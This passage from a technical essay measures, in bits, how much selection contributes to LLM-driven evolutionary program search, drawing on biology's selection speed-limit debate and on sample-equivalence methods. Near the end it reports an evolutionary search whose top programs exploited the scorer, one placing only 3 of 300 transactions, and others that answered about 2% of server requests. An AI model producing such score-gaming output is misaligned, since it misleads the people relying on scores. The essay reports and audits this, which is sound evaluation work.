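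Much more of the effect of earlier selection can be lost when later edits overwrite earlier ones. If the second round selects a fast sorting routine and the fourth round's edit replaces it, the final program may contain nothing that the second round selected.

In blockwise best-of-n, by contrast, the finished text contains every block that the scorer chose, so it reveals the whole path. The bound that Beirami and colleagues proved for this method is therefore exact, as long as the number of blocks is fixed and no two versions of a block tie. The neutral run is the unmodified model, which is also the fixed base.

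*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports this bound instead of the divergence itself, which was not straightforward to evaluate. With blocks of 16 tokens, the bound rises from 4.1 bits for 2 versions per block to 40 bits for 16 versions. Versions of such a short block will sometimes be identical, so the true divergences are probably somewhat lower.

Image generation falls between the two cases. *CoDe* (Singh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) steers a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture over many small steps. The method makes N versions of each block of steps and continues from the best. In one of the preferred settings, it chooses among 100 versions every 5 steps of a 500-step run. The bound for these 100 choices is 522 bits in total, but each block partly overwrites the last, and nobody knows how many of those bits remain in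 the final picture. Singh and colleagues considered the KL divergence intractable for images and used other measures of distance instead.

Selection can also fail to reach the endpoint because the scorer rates the current program, while the engineer wants the parent with the best descendants. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system of language-model agents that searches for better reinforcement learning algorithms and keeps three parents per round. In 26 of 50 pairs of parents kept in the same round, the best descendant came from the parent with the lower score, so picking the higher-scoring parent was no better than chance. This comparison leaves out the candidates that were rejected, though, and the score may have been more useful for those.

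### When the assumptions fail

The steady growth in the normal example depends on full inheritance, new variation in every round, and no upper limit on the score. If any of these conditions fails, the bound still holds, but the true figure can be far below it.

**Inheritance.** Suppose an edit keeps only a share of the parent's advantage over the starting program and then adds its random change.

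| Share kept | Mean score after five rounds | Bits from the neutral run after five rounds | Limit after many rounds (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 5.15 | 4.0 | none |
| 90% | 4.22 | 3.9 | 14.7 |
| 50% | 1.99 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Nothing | 1.03 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

At 50%, every round from the sixth on adds almost nothing, although each adds 2 bits to the selection budget. In the last row, each round is a best-of-four choice unrelated to the earlier ones, so only the final round affects the result.

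*Lineage Is Memory* (Yang and Shi, 2026) provides the best measurements of inheritance. It reports 1,750 searches in which a language model revised a prompt or a short program, with a limit of 8 evaluations for prompts and 12 for programs. In half of the searches in the main design, each revision started from the best candidate so far, and in the other half, from the original. Inheritance raised accuracy on unseen cases by an average of 0.238 across seven tasks. Parent-to-child retention, roughly the share of a parent's solved cases that its revision still solves, ranged from 0.70 to 1.00 across tasks. At 0.70, five unselected revisions in a row would keep about 17% of the original successes. Yang and Shi's loop avoids this loss by keeping the parent unless the revision is strictly better.

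Their two designs also differ in selection budget. Choosing among the original prompt and seven revisions of it is one choice among eight, or 3 bits. Seven rounds of choosing between a parent and its revision have a budget of 7 bits, with the same number of evaluations.

Selection adds fewer bits when the model has few distinct edits to offer. If it has only two equally likely edits for a given parent, best-of-four returns the better one 15 times out of 16, which is worth 0.66 bits instead of 0.92. The limit on the whole run can be tighter still. If neutral runs end on each of eight programs equally often, selection can move the distribution of final programs at most 3 bits from that of neutral runs.

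Suppose a program either works or doesn't, and each edit has a 10% chance of breaking a working program or repairing a broken one. After many edits without selection, half of all programs work. With best-of-four selection in every round, nearly all do, so the distribution of final programs diverges from the unselected one by just under the 1-bit maximum. Selection has to continue, because without it the edits would gradually break the programs again. Keeping a program working adds 0.15 bits per round to the divergence between paths. After 100 rounds, the bound is 92 bits and the divergence between paths is about 15 bits, but the divergence between final programs is still under 1 bit.

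Yang and Shi found that inheritance made little difference when scores could barely improve. On two of their seven tasks, scores were close to the maximum even when the model revised the prompt without seeing any failures. Inheritance changed accuracy by −0.002 and +0.010 on those two tasks, and added between 0.160 and 0.492 on the other five.

### Running the neutral control

When a language model makes the edits, nobody can write down the distribution of neutral runs, so the engineer has to generate a sample of them.

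Everything except the choice should stay the same: the model, its temperature, the prompt, the starting program, the number of rounds and the rule for handling broken code. *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (2026) applies a similar list to its own comparisons and does not call a comparison causal if two parts of the loop changed at once.

A neutral run must replace the scorer with random choice at every step that uses scores, and many systems have more than one such step. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026), the search loop draws parents from the top 20% of the pool, favouring higher scores, and discards the lowest-scoring candidates whenever the pool is full. A neutral run of this loop would have to randomize both steps.

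In *HypoEvolve*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of choosing parents by score in a system that develops hypotheses about which existing drugs might treat a given cancer. For comparison, they chose parents uniformly at random and kept everything else the same, including the evaluation. Choosing parents by score raised the final hypothesis by 0.090 on one external measure of biological support and by 0.156 on the other. From their description, candidates apparently still had to rank in the top six to survive each round, so these gains reflect only part of the selection in the loop.

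Feedback is harder to account for. Many systems show the model its parent's score or a list of failed tests, so information from the scorer reaches the program through the edit as well as through selection. Yang and Shi, for example, had a model revise a prompt for sorting bank customers' queries into 12 categories, whose names came from a public set of 77. The starting prompt contained none of the 12 names. After Yang and Shi added a sentence telling the model to copy facts from the feedback into the prompt, final prompts contained 11.7 of the names on average, and accuracy was 0.856. Picking the right 12 names from 77 takes 45 bits, even for a model that already knows all 77. Seven choices between a parent and its revision can supply at most 7 bits, so most of the information must have come from the failed examples, which included the expected answers.

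Comparing a run with a neutral one that chooses at random but still shows feedback measures only the effect of choosing. Measuring the scorer's whole influence requires a second control, with random choices and no feedback. The bound of T times the best-of-n formula does not apply to that second comparison, because the two runs draw their edits from different distributions.

The experimenter also has to decide how to handle broken programs. If the model retries in both runs until its code is valid, the divergence doesn't include selection for working code. If a program that crashes instead gets the lowest score, the neutral run should be able to keep it.

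Suppose the engineer completes 1,000 neutral runs of five edits each and scores the final programs. If 11 of them score at least as high as her selected program, her program has log₂(1000/11), or about 6.5, rank bits relative to the neutral runs, as expected in the normal example at a score of +5.15. Relative to single unselected edits, the same program would have almost 23 rank bits.

To estimate the KL divergence, she also needs repeated runs with selection. If both sets of final scores look roughly normal, she can put their means and variances into the formula above. This estimate compares scores, not texts, so it can miss changes that don't affect the score. It should not exceed the chain-rule bound by more than sampling error. If it does, the two sets of runs probably differ in something besides selection.

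Direct counting works only for short runs. After 20 rounds of the normal example, only about one neutral run in 480,000 would score as high as the average selected run. The engineer could fit normal curves to a few hundred runs of each kind, but she would be assuming the shape of a tail she has never observed. For long runs, the chain-rule bound may be the only figure she can defend.

### Where unselected rewriting leads

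In the normal example, unselected edits drift outwards without limit. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) found in *Mutation Without Variation* that a language model's edits mostly don't.

Their programs control an agent on a grid, in a small language with commands for moving, turning, sensing and branching. In each step, the model gets the current program and an instruction to change it, and the new program replaces the old one regardless of how it behaves. The model never sees a score. If the new program is invalid, the model gets the reason and tries again, with a second model as a backup. Each chain runs for 300 accepted changes.

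Gurkan and colleagues counted the distinct programs and distinct skeletons in each chain. A skeleton is a program with every action, direction, sensor and logical operator replaced by a blank. Changing a right turn to a left turn makes a new program with the same skeleton.

The first experiment ran 150 chains with Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, using 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs. In 71% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 100 distinct programs in 300 steps, and in 87% it produced fewer than 20 skeletons. Another 150 chains used a standard operator from genetic programming, which replaces a random part of the program with random code. These averaged about 270 programs and 143 skeletons, so the model's low counts were not due to the small size of the language.

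The second experiment ran 30 chains for each of four wordings, all from the same medium-sized program.

| Instruction asks for | Distinct programs | Distinct skeletons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploratory modifications | 269 | 140 |
| Minor but meaningful modifications | 52 | 6 |
| A slightly restructured program | 44 | 16 |
| A small mutation | 52 | 1.7 |

With the last three wordings, new programs became rare after the first 50 to 100 steps. Many chains fell into short cycles. In one chain, the model spent most of the 300 steps alternating between the same two programs.

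Small differences in wording had effects that would be hard to predict. From the smallest starting program, five instructions asking for slight or minor changes each led to only 4 distinct programs, while one asking for "minor but meaningful modifications" led to 41. The size of the starting program also mattered. In the paper's full results, 35 of the 50 chains from the largest program reached at least 100 distinct programs, compared with 5 from the smallest and 4 from the medium one. This is a larger effect than the modest one Gurkan and colleagues describe.

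The third experiment compared seven models on the four wordings. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 distinct programs, all with the same skeleton. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301, counting the starting program, so that chain never repeated a program. Gurkan and colleagues ran two models both with and without reasoning, and both explored more with it. But this experiment had only one chain for each combination of model and wording, and a single chain can mislead. In the first experiment, the "exploratory modifications" wording produced only 162 programs from a starting program that averaged 269 in later runs.

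These results show that a neutral run may narrow instead of spreading out, which also moves it away from a fixed base. If a single edit produces a certain skeleton one time in sixteen, and a long chain of unselected edits nearly always ends on it, the neutral run is close to 4 bits from the base without any selection. The control must also have exactly as many rounds as the selected run, because edits can cycle. For example, a model that alternates between two programs ends on one after an even number of edits and on the other after an odd number.

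The experiments cover only one small programming language, which models have seen far less often than Python, and they compare the text of programs, not their behavior. Gurkan and colleagues also leave open how selection interacts with these cycles. A scorer that rejects both programs in a cycle might push the model out of it, or the model might produce nothing else. Gurkan and colleagues suggest running chains without selection before a search, to find an instruction that keeps producing new programs. Those chains can also serve as neutral runs if the engineer uses the same prompt, starting program and number of rounds in the search.

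## Bits per generation in populations that recombine

Instead of following a single lineage, the engineer could keep a pool of twenty programs. In each round she would discard the worse ten and ask the model for ten replacements, each combining parts of two survivors. Biologists call this mixing recombination. They have long disagreed about how many bits selection can add per generation in populations that recombine. Their answers range from about one bit to thousands.

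### The one-bit limit

In 1961 the geneticist Motoo Kimura put the maximum at one bit per generation, for a population that doubles by reproduction before selection halves it. A single gene variant shows why this seems right. Suppose one individual in 1,024 carries a useful variant. If the variant takes over the population, its share grows 1,024-fold, which is a gain of 10 bits. Killing half of each generation can at most double the variant's share, even if only individuals without it die. The variant therefore needs at least ten generations to take over.

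*A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) restates a similar limit that Worden first published in 1995. If each pair of parents has c offspring on average, a species gains at most about log₂(c/2) bits per generation in the long run. That is 1 bit for four offspring and 3 bits for sixteen, shared among all the species' traits. These bits measure how tightly the species' visible traits cluster. A species that goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to entirely blue-eyed gains one bit, as does one whose spread of body weights narrows from 10 kg to 5 kg. A rise in average weight adds no bits if the spread stays the same.

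In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), Yudkowsky estimated that mammals gain at most about one bit per gene pool per generation. He combined this with the rule "one mutation, one death", which holds that it takes one death on average to remove a harmful copying error from the population, however mild the harm. Using a rate of one error per hundred million DNA bases per generation, he concluded that selection could maintain only about a hundred million meaningful bases in a mammal, or 25 megabytes.

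### The simulations that disagreed

Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check his argument. Parents mated at random, each pair had four children, and the better half of the population survived. With a 10% chance of error at each site, the limit from his argument was about 10 correct sites, but the simulated population maintained 20.

Wei Dai, one of the commenters, rewrote the program to run faster. He found that the number of correct sites grew with the inverse square of the error rate, whereas Yudkowsky had argued that it grew with the inverse. With 1,000 sites and an error rate of 0.5%, about 947 sites stayed correct, compared with the limit of 200 under Yudkowsky's argument. Another commenter changed the program so that each child copied a single parent. The population then maintained 6 sites at an error rate of 10%, 12 or 13 at 5%, and 27 at 2.5%. These results fit the inverse rule,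 which shows that recombination caused the difference.

Dai explained it with two parents that each have 100 good genes and 100 bad ones. Mixing might give them two children with 110 good genes and two with 90. If the second two die, each survivor has ten fewer bad genes than its parents after one generation. A later summary on LessWrong identifies the same flaw, that one death can remove many mutations even if it takes a death to remove each one. Yudkowsky added a warning to his essay and withdrew the 25-megabyte calculation, but he kept the wider belief that evolution has some speed limit.

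### MacKay's result

The physicist David MacKay had already derived the faster rate in a 1999 paper, and he repeated it in a 2003 textbook. In his model a genome has G sites, each right or wrong, and fitness is the number that are right. A random genome has G/2 right on average, with a standard deviation of √G/2. In a large population the numbers follow a normal distribution closely, and the better half of a normal distribution averages 0.80 standard deviations above the mean. Keeping the better half therefore adds

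0.80 × √G/2 ≈ 0.4√G correct sites

With 10,000 sites, the average rises from 5,000 to 5,040.

Recombination lets the population repeat this gain. The survivors' scores have only 60% of the original spread, so copying the survivors and culling again gains less. If each site of each child instead comes from a survivor picked at random, the sites again vary independently, the spread returns almost to its original size, and the next culling adds another 0.4√G.

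This thorough mixing is an idealization, because children with two parents inherit some of their parents' combinations intact. That holds the spread at about 78% of its full size and the gain at about 0.31√G per generation. The two-parent version also accounts for Dai's simulation. Errors remove correct sites in proportion to F, the number of correct sites. When most sites are wrong, culling restores them roughly in proportion to √F, so the two balance when F is proportional to the inverse square of the error rate. Most of Dai's 1,000 sites ended up correct, so his case needs the full calculation, which predicts about 940 correct sites, close to the 947 he observed.

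### Correct sites are not bits

It seems odd that a culling worth one bit can correct forty sites. Dai illustrated the puzzle with a test of 100 true/false questions. Alice knows none of the answers. Bob has the answer key but can send her only one bit. If he sends the answer to one question, she can expect a score of 50.5. If he tells her whether "true" or "false" is the more common answer, and she gives that answer to every question, she can expect 54.

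Alice has four more correct answers than guessing would give her, but she doesn't know which ones they are. Each answer is right with probability 0.54 instead of 0.5, so its KL divergence from a guess is

0.54 log₂(0.54/0.5) + 0.46 log₂(0.46/0.5) ≈ 0.0046 bits

Over 100 questions that comes to 0.46 bits, less than the one bit Bob sent.

MacKay's sites work the same way. Each site's chance of being right rises by 0.4/√G in the first generation. For small shifts, the divergence per site is about 2.89 times the square of the shift, so the sum over G sites is again 0.46 bits, whatever G is. Before mixing, the surviving genomes are exactly 1 bit from the base, because selection made each of them twice as likely. The other 0.54 bits were in combinations of sites, which thorough mixing breaks up.

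The divergence grows with the square of the shift, so a shift of the same size adds more bits in a later generation than in an earlier one. After five generations each site has moved five times as far as after one, which gives 25 × 0.46, or 11.5 bits. The table compares thorough mixing with simply copying the survivors, for 10,000 sites and a very large population without mutation.

| Cullings | Sites gained, copying | Sites gained, mixing | KL from random genomes, copying (bits) | KL from random genomes, mixing (bits) |
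| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 64 | 80 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 113 | 199 | 5 | 11.5 |
| 10 | 169 | 399 | 10 | 45.9 |

With two parents per child, the sum over sites after five cullings is about 8 bits, still more than five. If no correct variant is lost by chance, thorough mixing gets every site right after about 197 generations. The population then holds 10,000 bits, an average of about 51 bits per culling.

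Five cullings with thorough mixing add 2√G correct sites, but five bits from Bob could raise Alice's expected score on G questions by at most about 1.32√G, whatever code they used. Culling half of a population must therefore be able to supply more than one bit. It takes one bit to specify whether a particular individual survives, and the breeder makes that decision for every individual. Keeping ten of twenty means choosing one of 184,756 possible sets of survivors, which is a selection budget of 17.5 bits.

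Dai counted the bits this way in the 2007 discussion. Yudkowsky replied that those bits would not all end up in the gene pool, and Dai later agreed that the count wasn't really relevant. Yudkowsky was right that most of the bits are usually lost, as the 0.46 bits from the first culling show. But the count is still a valid upper limit, unlike the figure of one bit.

### Worden's reply

Worden's 2022 paper makes two objections to MacKay's argument. One is that MacKay never defined the information he was counting. This has some merit, since counting correct sites is not the same as counting bits, but it doesn't show that the limit of one bit per generation holds. If every site were a visible trait, Worden's measure would equal the KL divergence summed over sites. A population with four offspring per pair would then gain 8 to 11.5 bits over five generations, more than the 5 bits Worden's limit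 allows.

His case therefore depends on the other objection, that additive fitness is too unrealistic to apply to any living species. Protein folding is not a sum of contributions from separate DNA bases. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if any of its enzymes fails, so Worden argues that fitness is at least closer to a product than to a sum.

Multiplying the factors instead of adding them would change nothing here, because culling uses only the ranking, and ranking by a product of positive factors is the same as ranking by the sum of their logarithms. The objection does hold when the parts interact, so that a change that helps one genome harms another, because mixing two good genomes can then produce a bad one.

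Worden also gives an example in which a new sense organ requires 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20%. The probability of getting all 40 bits by chance is about one in a trillion, so he divides the organ into ten stages of 4 bits, each of which raises fitness by 2%. A variant that starts in one individual in sixteen and has a 2% advantage needs about 130 generations to reach half the population. Ten stages take 1,300 generations, so the rate is about 0.03 bits per generation. Worden can't think of a way for sex to speed up the spread.

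If the stages are useful independently, all ten variants can spread at once in a recombining population, because offspring can inherit them from different ancestors. The 40 bits then take about 130 generations instead of 1,300. If each stage is useless without the one before, recombination doesn't provide this speedup, and Worden's figure still holds. How much of real biology fits each case is an empirical question that can't be settled with either model.

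### What selection can maintain against errors

Watkins, in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel* (2008), treats breeding as a way to send a message, which avoids the question of which sites are correct. Alice, a prisoner, catches wild fruit flies and chooses which ones breed. After many generations she releases the flies. Bob catches one, reads its genome and tries to work out what she was selecting for. The most information she can reliably send him is the amount that selection can put into a genome.

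Bob is allowed to catch only one fly. If he could catch many, Alice could encode her message in the mix of types across the population in a single generation, with each fly carrying only a tiny part of it. But Watkins wanted to explain how each organism comes to contain the instructions for building itself.

Let u be the chance of an error at each site in each generation. If Alice keeps half the flies each time and needs them all to have the same genome, she can maintain at most 0.69/u bits. Without recombination, no method of selection can maintain more than on the order of (log N)/u bits in a population of N. If recombination mixes the genomes thoroughly, the result for very long genomes is about 0.115/u² bits. At an error rate of one in a thousand, that is about 115,000 bits, compared with 690 when all the genomes must be identical.

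The larger amount is spread across many sites, each only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Watkins compares this to an error-correcting code, which protects a message by distributing it over many unreliable symbols. Reaching this capacity requires a population of more than about 1/(4u) members, or 250 in this example. Without recombination, the required population would grow exponentially with 1/u, making it impractically large at low error rates.

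### A bound for any population

Hledík and colleagues prove a limit on accumulation that requires neither additive fitness nor a particular kind of mixing. They compare the population under selection with the same population without it, as the engineer does with her neutral run. Their cost of selection, C, is the KL divergence between picking a parent with selection and picking one at random from the current population. If only the better half reproduces, each survivor is twice as likely to be picked, so C is 1 bit. The information gained per generation is then at most

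k × N × C bits

where N is the population size and k is the number of selected parents per offspring, which is 1 without sex and 2 when selection acts on both parents. The next generation comes from kN picks of a parent, each pick differs from a random one by C bits, and the chain rule adds them up.

How much of this a population achieves depends on the strength of selection. Suppose one individual in a population of 100 carries a useful variant, and only that individual may reproduce. The variant takes over in one generation, whereas without selection it would have had a 1 in 100 chance of eventually taking over. The information gained and the cost are both log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. With k = 1 the bound is 664 bits, but the population gained only one bit per unit of cost because all 100 picks of a parent repeated the same choice.

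Weak selection barely raises the variant's chance of taking over and adds very little information in total. But its small effects in different generations each contribute to the final outcome instead of repeating one another, so the information gained per unit of cost can approach N bits. Much of the cost of strong selection goes toward making the variant spread faster, which makes no difference to the result once the variant has taken over.

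A trait can depend on thousands of weakly selected sites. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 sites, free recombination and a 1% advantage for each favourable variant. Selection averaging only 0.0012 bits per generation kept the trait 88 bits away from its neutral distribution. Each site contributed 0.088 bits, which corresponds to having the favourable variant about 67% of the time instead of 50%.

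The 88 bits are the amount that selection maintained, not the amount it added each generation. At a cost of 0.0012, selection can add at most 2 × 40 × 0.0012, or about 0.1 bits per generation, so building up 88 bits would take at least 900 generations. In larger simulations, populations without recombination maintained less information at any given cost. Strong selection was also less efficient, partly because chance associations between sites interfered with it.

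For a population of 10,000 and a modest cost of 0.03, the bound is 600 bits per generation. Hledík and colleagues doubt that human evolution came near that rate, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains.

### Information without a neutral run

Peck and Waxman define the information created by selection as how much easier it becomes to describe an organism once we use the theory of natural selection as well as the fitness of every possible type. This definition doesn't compare the organism to a neutral population. Each type gets a binary code word from the list 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on. With fourteen types and words assigned at random, the average length is 2.43 digits. Natural selection predicts that fitter types will be more common, so they should get the shorter words. If the organism is the fittest type, its word has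 one digit and the saving is 1.43 bits.

They developed the measure partly because counting the sites that selection protects can fail badly. In their example, a genome has 5 million sites, and the effect of each site depends on all the others. Evolution stops at the first genome that no single change can improve, which it reaches after about 17 beneficial mutations. Selection now protects every site, since any change would do harm. Counting two bits per site therefore gives 10 million bits, even though almost the whole sequence is still the random one it started with.

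KL divergence from a neutral run can fail on the same example. Suppose both runs start from the same genome and last long enough for mutation to scramble the neutral one completely. The selected genome has hardly changed, so the divergence is almost 10 million bits, nearly all of it from preserving an arbitrary starting sequence. Averaging over many random starting genomes before comparing reduces the divergence to a few tens of bits. Ranking gives a similar answer. The final genome is fitter than its 15 million neighbours, whose fitness values are effectively random, so it ranks at about one in 15 million of all genomes, or 24 rank bits.

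An engineer who wants to know how much selection improved her programs should therefore start her runs from many different programs. If she uses only one, the divergence may mostly show that selection stopped the pool from drifting away from it.

Peck and Waxman's measure doesn't have this problem, but it cannot separate selection from other causes of success. Suppose rewriting without selection ends at the best of 1,024 possible programs half the time. If selection makes that outcome certain, it supplies 1 bit. But the program has 10 rank bits when all types count equally, and Peck and Waxman's measure is within 4 bits of that. Their measure is better suited to questions about how well adapted the result is.

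### From breeding to other loops

The ceiling from counting sets of survivors applies to any loop. If the engineer keeps m of N programs, selection can move the pool at most

log₂(number of ways to choose m from N) bits

further per generation from a neutral run that keeps m at random. It makes no difference how the model combines the survivors, as long as it doesn't see the scores. Keeping one of four gives 2 bits, as in a single lineage, and keeping ten of twenty gives 17.5. If she pairs off the twenty programs at random and keeps the better of each pair, the ceiling is 10 bits, one for each comparison. Five rounds of keeping ten of twenty have a ceiling of 87.5 bits, and picking the best program from the final pool adds up to 4.3 more.

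These ceilings apply to the whole population. Hledík and colleagues show that the divergence for one randomly drawn member cannot exceed the divergence for the population. An engineer delivering a single program should compare single programs from selected and neutral runs, as Watkins's Bob examines a single fly.

How close recombination brings a loop to its ceiling depends on how separable the parts of a candidate are. *Sexual and Asexual Paradigms in Evolution* (Andrews and Salzberg, 2004) generalizes MacKay's model to help explain when genetic algorithms, which breed candidate solutions, outperform hill-climbing, which makes small random changes. In MacKay's model, the children of two parents score the same on average as the parents did, while random mutation lowers the average once most sites are right. This suggests that the engineer can check her own loop by combining random pairs of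 survivors and comparing the children's average score with their parents'. If parents averaging 72 have children averaging 71, mixing lowers scores only slightly and restores variety. If the children average 50, most combinations are breaking something, and the √G rate is a poor estimate for her loop.

Hledík and colleagues note that in artificial selection and genetic algorithms, raising selection intensity beyond some point speeds up the immediate response but reduces the long-term one, because the population loses variety. For example, if only one program out of twenty is kept, the model has no other program to recombine it with.

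The one-bit figure comes from biology. Mammals have few offspring, and a species that loses too many of them dies out. A computer can keep one candidate in a thousand and refill the pool immediately. The limits on maintenance also assume that every generation copies every genome with errors. A computer can store survivors exactly, so preserving them requires no selection unless the loop rewrites every candidate in every round.

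## Converting a search result into an equivalent number of independent samples

Measuring a loop against neutral runs requires repeating the whole loop many times, and measuring KL divergence from the base model requires token probabilities, which are often unavailable for commercial models. The engineer can get a figure in bits without repeating the loop or knowing those probabilities. She draws a pool of independent programs from the model, scores them with the loop's scorer, and works out how many draws it would take for the best of them to match the loop's result. The base-2 logarithm of this equivalent sample count is the figure in bits. If the loop's final program is as good as the expected best of 500 draws, the figure is 8.97 bits.

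### The calculation

The pool method described earlier averages the winner's true value over every group of n samples in a pool. Here the engineer instead averages the winner's score for each n and looks for the n at which that average reaches the loop's result.

Suppose a pool of eight programs scores 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 80, and the loop's final programs score 75 on average over several runs. There are 56 ways to choose five programs from the eight. The program scoring 80 is the best in 35 of these groups, the one scoring 70 in 15, the one scoring 60 in 5, and the one scoring 50 in 1. The average best score is therefore 75, the same as the loop's average, so the equivalent sample count is 5, or 2.32 bits. With four programs per group, the average would be 72.

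Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, compared this estimator with two others and recommended the one that lets a group contain the same sample twice, because it had the smallest mean squared error in their simulations. But it understates the best of n, which makes the loop look stronger than it is. In the pool of eight, it doesn't reach 75 until n is nearly 8, which would give the loop 2.9 bits. The unbiased estimator seems the better choice here, though the two agree closely when the pool is much larger than n.

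Failed draws stay in the pool with the lowest score, because leaving them out would lower the number of bits. When Oved and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 write programs for a geometry problem, only 1,612 of 8,000 attempts were valid, so excluding the invalid ones would lower the count by 2.31 bits.

Rank bits for the same result are usually a little higher. If scores follow a normal distribution, a program that matches the expected best of 1,024 draws has 10.75 rank bits, compared with 10 bits by this method.

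### The ceiling set by the pool

Pool size limits this measure just as it limits rank bits. The best of all 8,000 samples is the pool's top program, so the measure can't exceed log₂ 8,000, or 12.97 bits. If no sample scores as high as the loop's program, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 8,000 base programs would match it, which gives a lower bound of 11.4 rank bits rather than 13.

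Raising the ceiling to 20 bits would take about a million draws. Oved and colleagues measured 4,000 to 6,000 tokens per draw, so one task would take 4 to 6 billion tokens.

The alternative is to fit a curve to the pool's highest scores and extend it to higher ones. *Web Scale on a Budget* (2026) uses a standard method from flood prediction to estimate how often a search engine would rank a wrong document above the right one. The method is to count how often scores exceed a high threshold, then fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which they exceed it. The estimated chance of reaching a much higher score is the fraction of scores above the threshold times the chance, under the fitted curve, that a score above the threshold gets that high.

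A theorem justifies this family of curves for nearly all continuous distributions if the threshold is high enough, but it doesn't determine which member of the family is right. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) applies the corresponding theorem for maxima to best-of-n. After rescaling, the highest score in a large sample follows one of three types of distribution, corresponding roughly to power-law tails, exponential-like tails and tails with an upper limit.

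For example, suppose 1 program in 100 scores at least 70, 1 in 1,000 scores at least 80, and the loop's program scores 100. Four curves that fit the first two figures give very different estimates of the equivalent number of independent samples.

| Assumed tail | Share of programs scoring at least 100 | Rank bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power law | 1 in 47,000 | 15.5 |
| Exponential | 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 |
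| Normal | 1 in 520,000 | 19.0 |
| Upper limit of 95 | none | no finite figure |

All four curves predict about one program or fewer above 90 in a pool of 8,000, so the pool would give little evidence for choosing between them. Sometimes the task rules out one of the curves. *Web Scale on a Budget* points out that a score with a maximum can't have a power-law tail. This applies to circle packing, where the circles have to fit in the square, but the maximum score still has to be guessed.

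A common shortcut is to plot the logarithm of the share of samples above each score and draw a straight line through the top few points. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that this assumes an exponential tail and is wrong for normal, lognormal, power-law and bounded scores.

Pass/fail benchmarks have a similar limit. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that when a model makes n attempts at each problem, the success counts generally don't determine its failure rate over more than n attempts, however many problems there are. For a Llama model on mathematics problems, for example, the counts from 16 attempts were compatible with failure rates at 1,000 attempts that differed by a factor of 2,612. A forecast from a fitted curve may still be accurate, but it needs evidence beyond the counts.

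### Evolution against sampling at equal cost

In their October 2026 paper on token costs, Oved and colleagues made this comparison on five tasks. Three were systems problems (planning broadcasts, scheduling transactions and allocating work to language-model servers). The other two were packing circles into a square and the Heilbronn problem, which asks how to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. They ran each of three evolutionary search methods (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) 40 times on each task, with 200 proposals per run. All 600 runs used gpt-5-mini. They also drew 8,000 independent programs for each task.

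The earlier figure of 5.7 times as many tokens per proposal as per independent sample is an average over tasks, which ranged from 4.6 on circle packing to 7.2 on transaction scheduling. Proposals use more tokens because their prompts include the program being edited and part of the archive of earlier ones. Adjusting for the average ratio subtracts a fixed log₂ 5.7, or 2.51 bits, from the loop's gain over sampling. For example, if 200 proposals produce a program with an equivalent sample count of 4,000, the gain is log₂(4,000/200), or 4.32 bits, when each proposal counts as one sample. The same number of tokens would have produced 1,140 samples, so the adjusted gain is 1.81 bits.

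Before the audit, the largest lead came from the program described earlier, found by AdaEvolve, that placed 3 of the 300 transactions. Accounting for token use did not change this lead, because the search had found the exploit early and with few tokens. Oved and colleagues re-ran the leading programs from both sides and kept only those that placed every transaction, which cut the lead from 406% to 2%. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit. On the server task, the best programs in 22 of 120 runs answered only about 2% of requests, but a check on the success rate excluded them from the results.

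At equal tokens and after the audit, evolution led by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 pairings, and sampling led by 1% in one. In the remaining three, all on the Heilbronn problem, evolution led by 23% to 28%.

Oved and colleagues caution that the range they compared favours sampling. They stopped each comparison where the pool of samples ran out, so they used only about a fifth of the evolutionary data. At that point most of the sampling curves were nearly flat and the evolutionary ones were still rising, so evolution's measured leads are lower bounds.

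The pattern held for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the two mathematical tasks, with leads of 1% to 7% on circle packing and 17% to 26% on Heilbronn. It did not hold for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the systems tasks, where evolution led by 53% to 59% on the broadcast planner, compared with at most 5% with gpt-5-mini. The size of the lead therefore depends on the model as well as the task.

### Why a score margin is not a margin in bits

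The comparisons ended with the whole pool, so whenever evolution led, its program had beaten the best one in the pool. Leads of 0.1% and 28% therefore both convert to "above the ceiling", and we can't tell from the percentages which result was harder to reach by sampling.

The gain from the last doubling of the pool, quoted earlier for two of the tasks, can be used to estimate roughly how many more doublings sampling would need to close each lead. The estimate is the number of times that gain must compound to equal the lead, assuming sampling's progress never slows.

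| Task | Evolution's lead | Gain from the last doubling | Further doublings needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broadcast planner (EvoX, AdaEvolve) | 5% | 3.63% | 1.4 |
| Transaction scheduling | 2–4% | 0.44% | 5–9 |
| Heilbronn | 23–28% | 1.37% | 15–18 |
| Circle packing | 1–4% | 0.00% | 100 or more |

A 5% lead on the broadcast planner equals little more than one bit, while matching a 4% lead on circle packing may take more samples than anyone could feasibly draw. Measured in bits, evolution could have helped most on circle packing, even though the score hardly moved. These estimates are extrapolations, with all the weaknesses described above. A flat curve can also start rising again if the model occasionally writes a much better kind of program that 8,000 draws happened to miss.

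Another problem with percentages is that they depend on where the scale starts. Adding 100 points to every program's score would shrink every percentage lead but leave the equivalent sample counts unchanged.

### Restarts and depth

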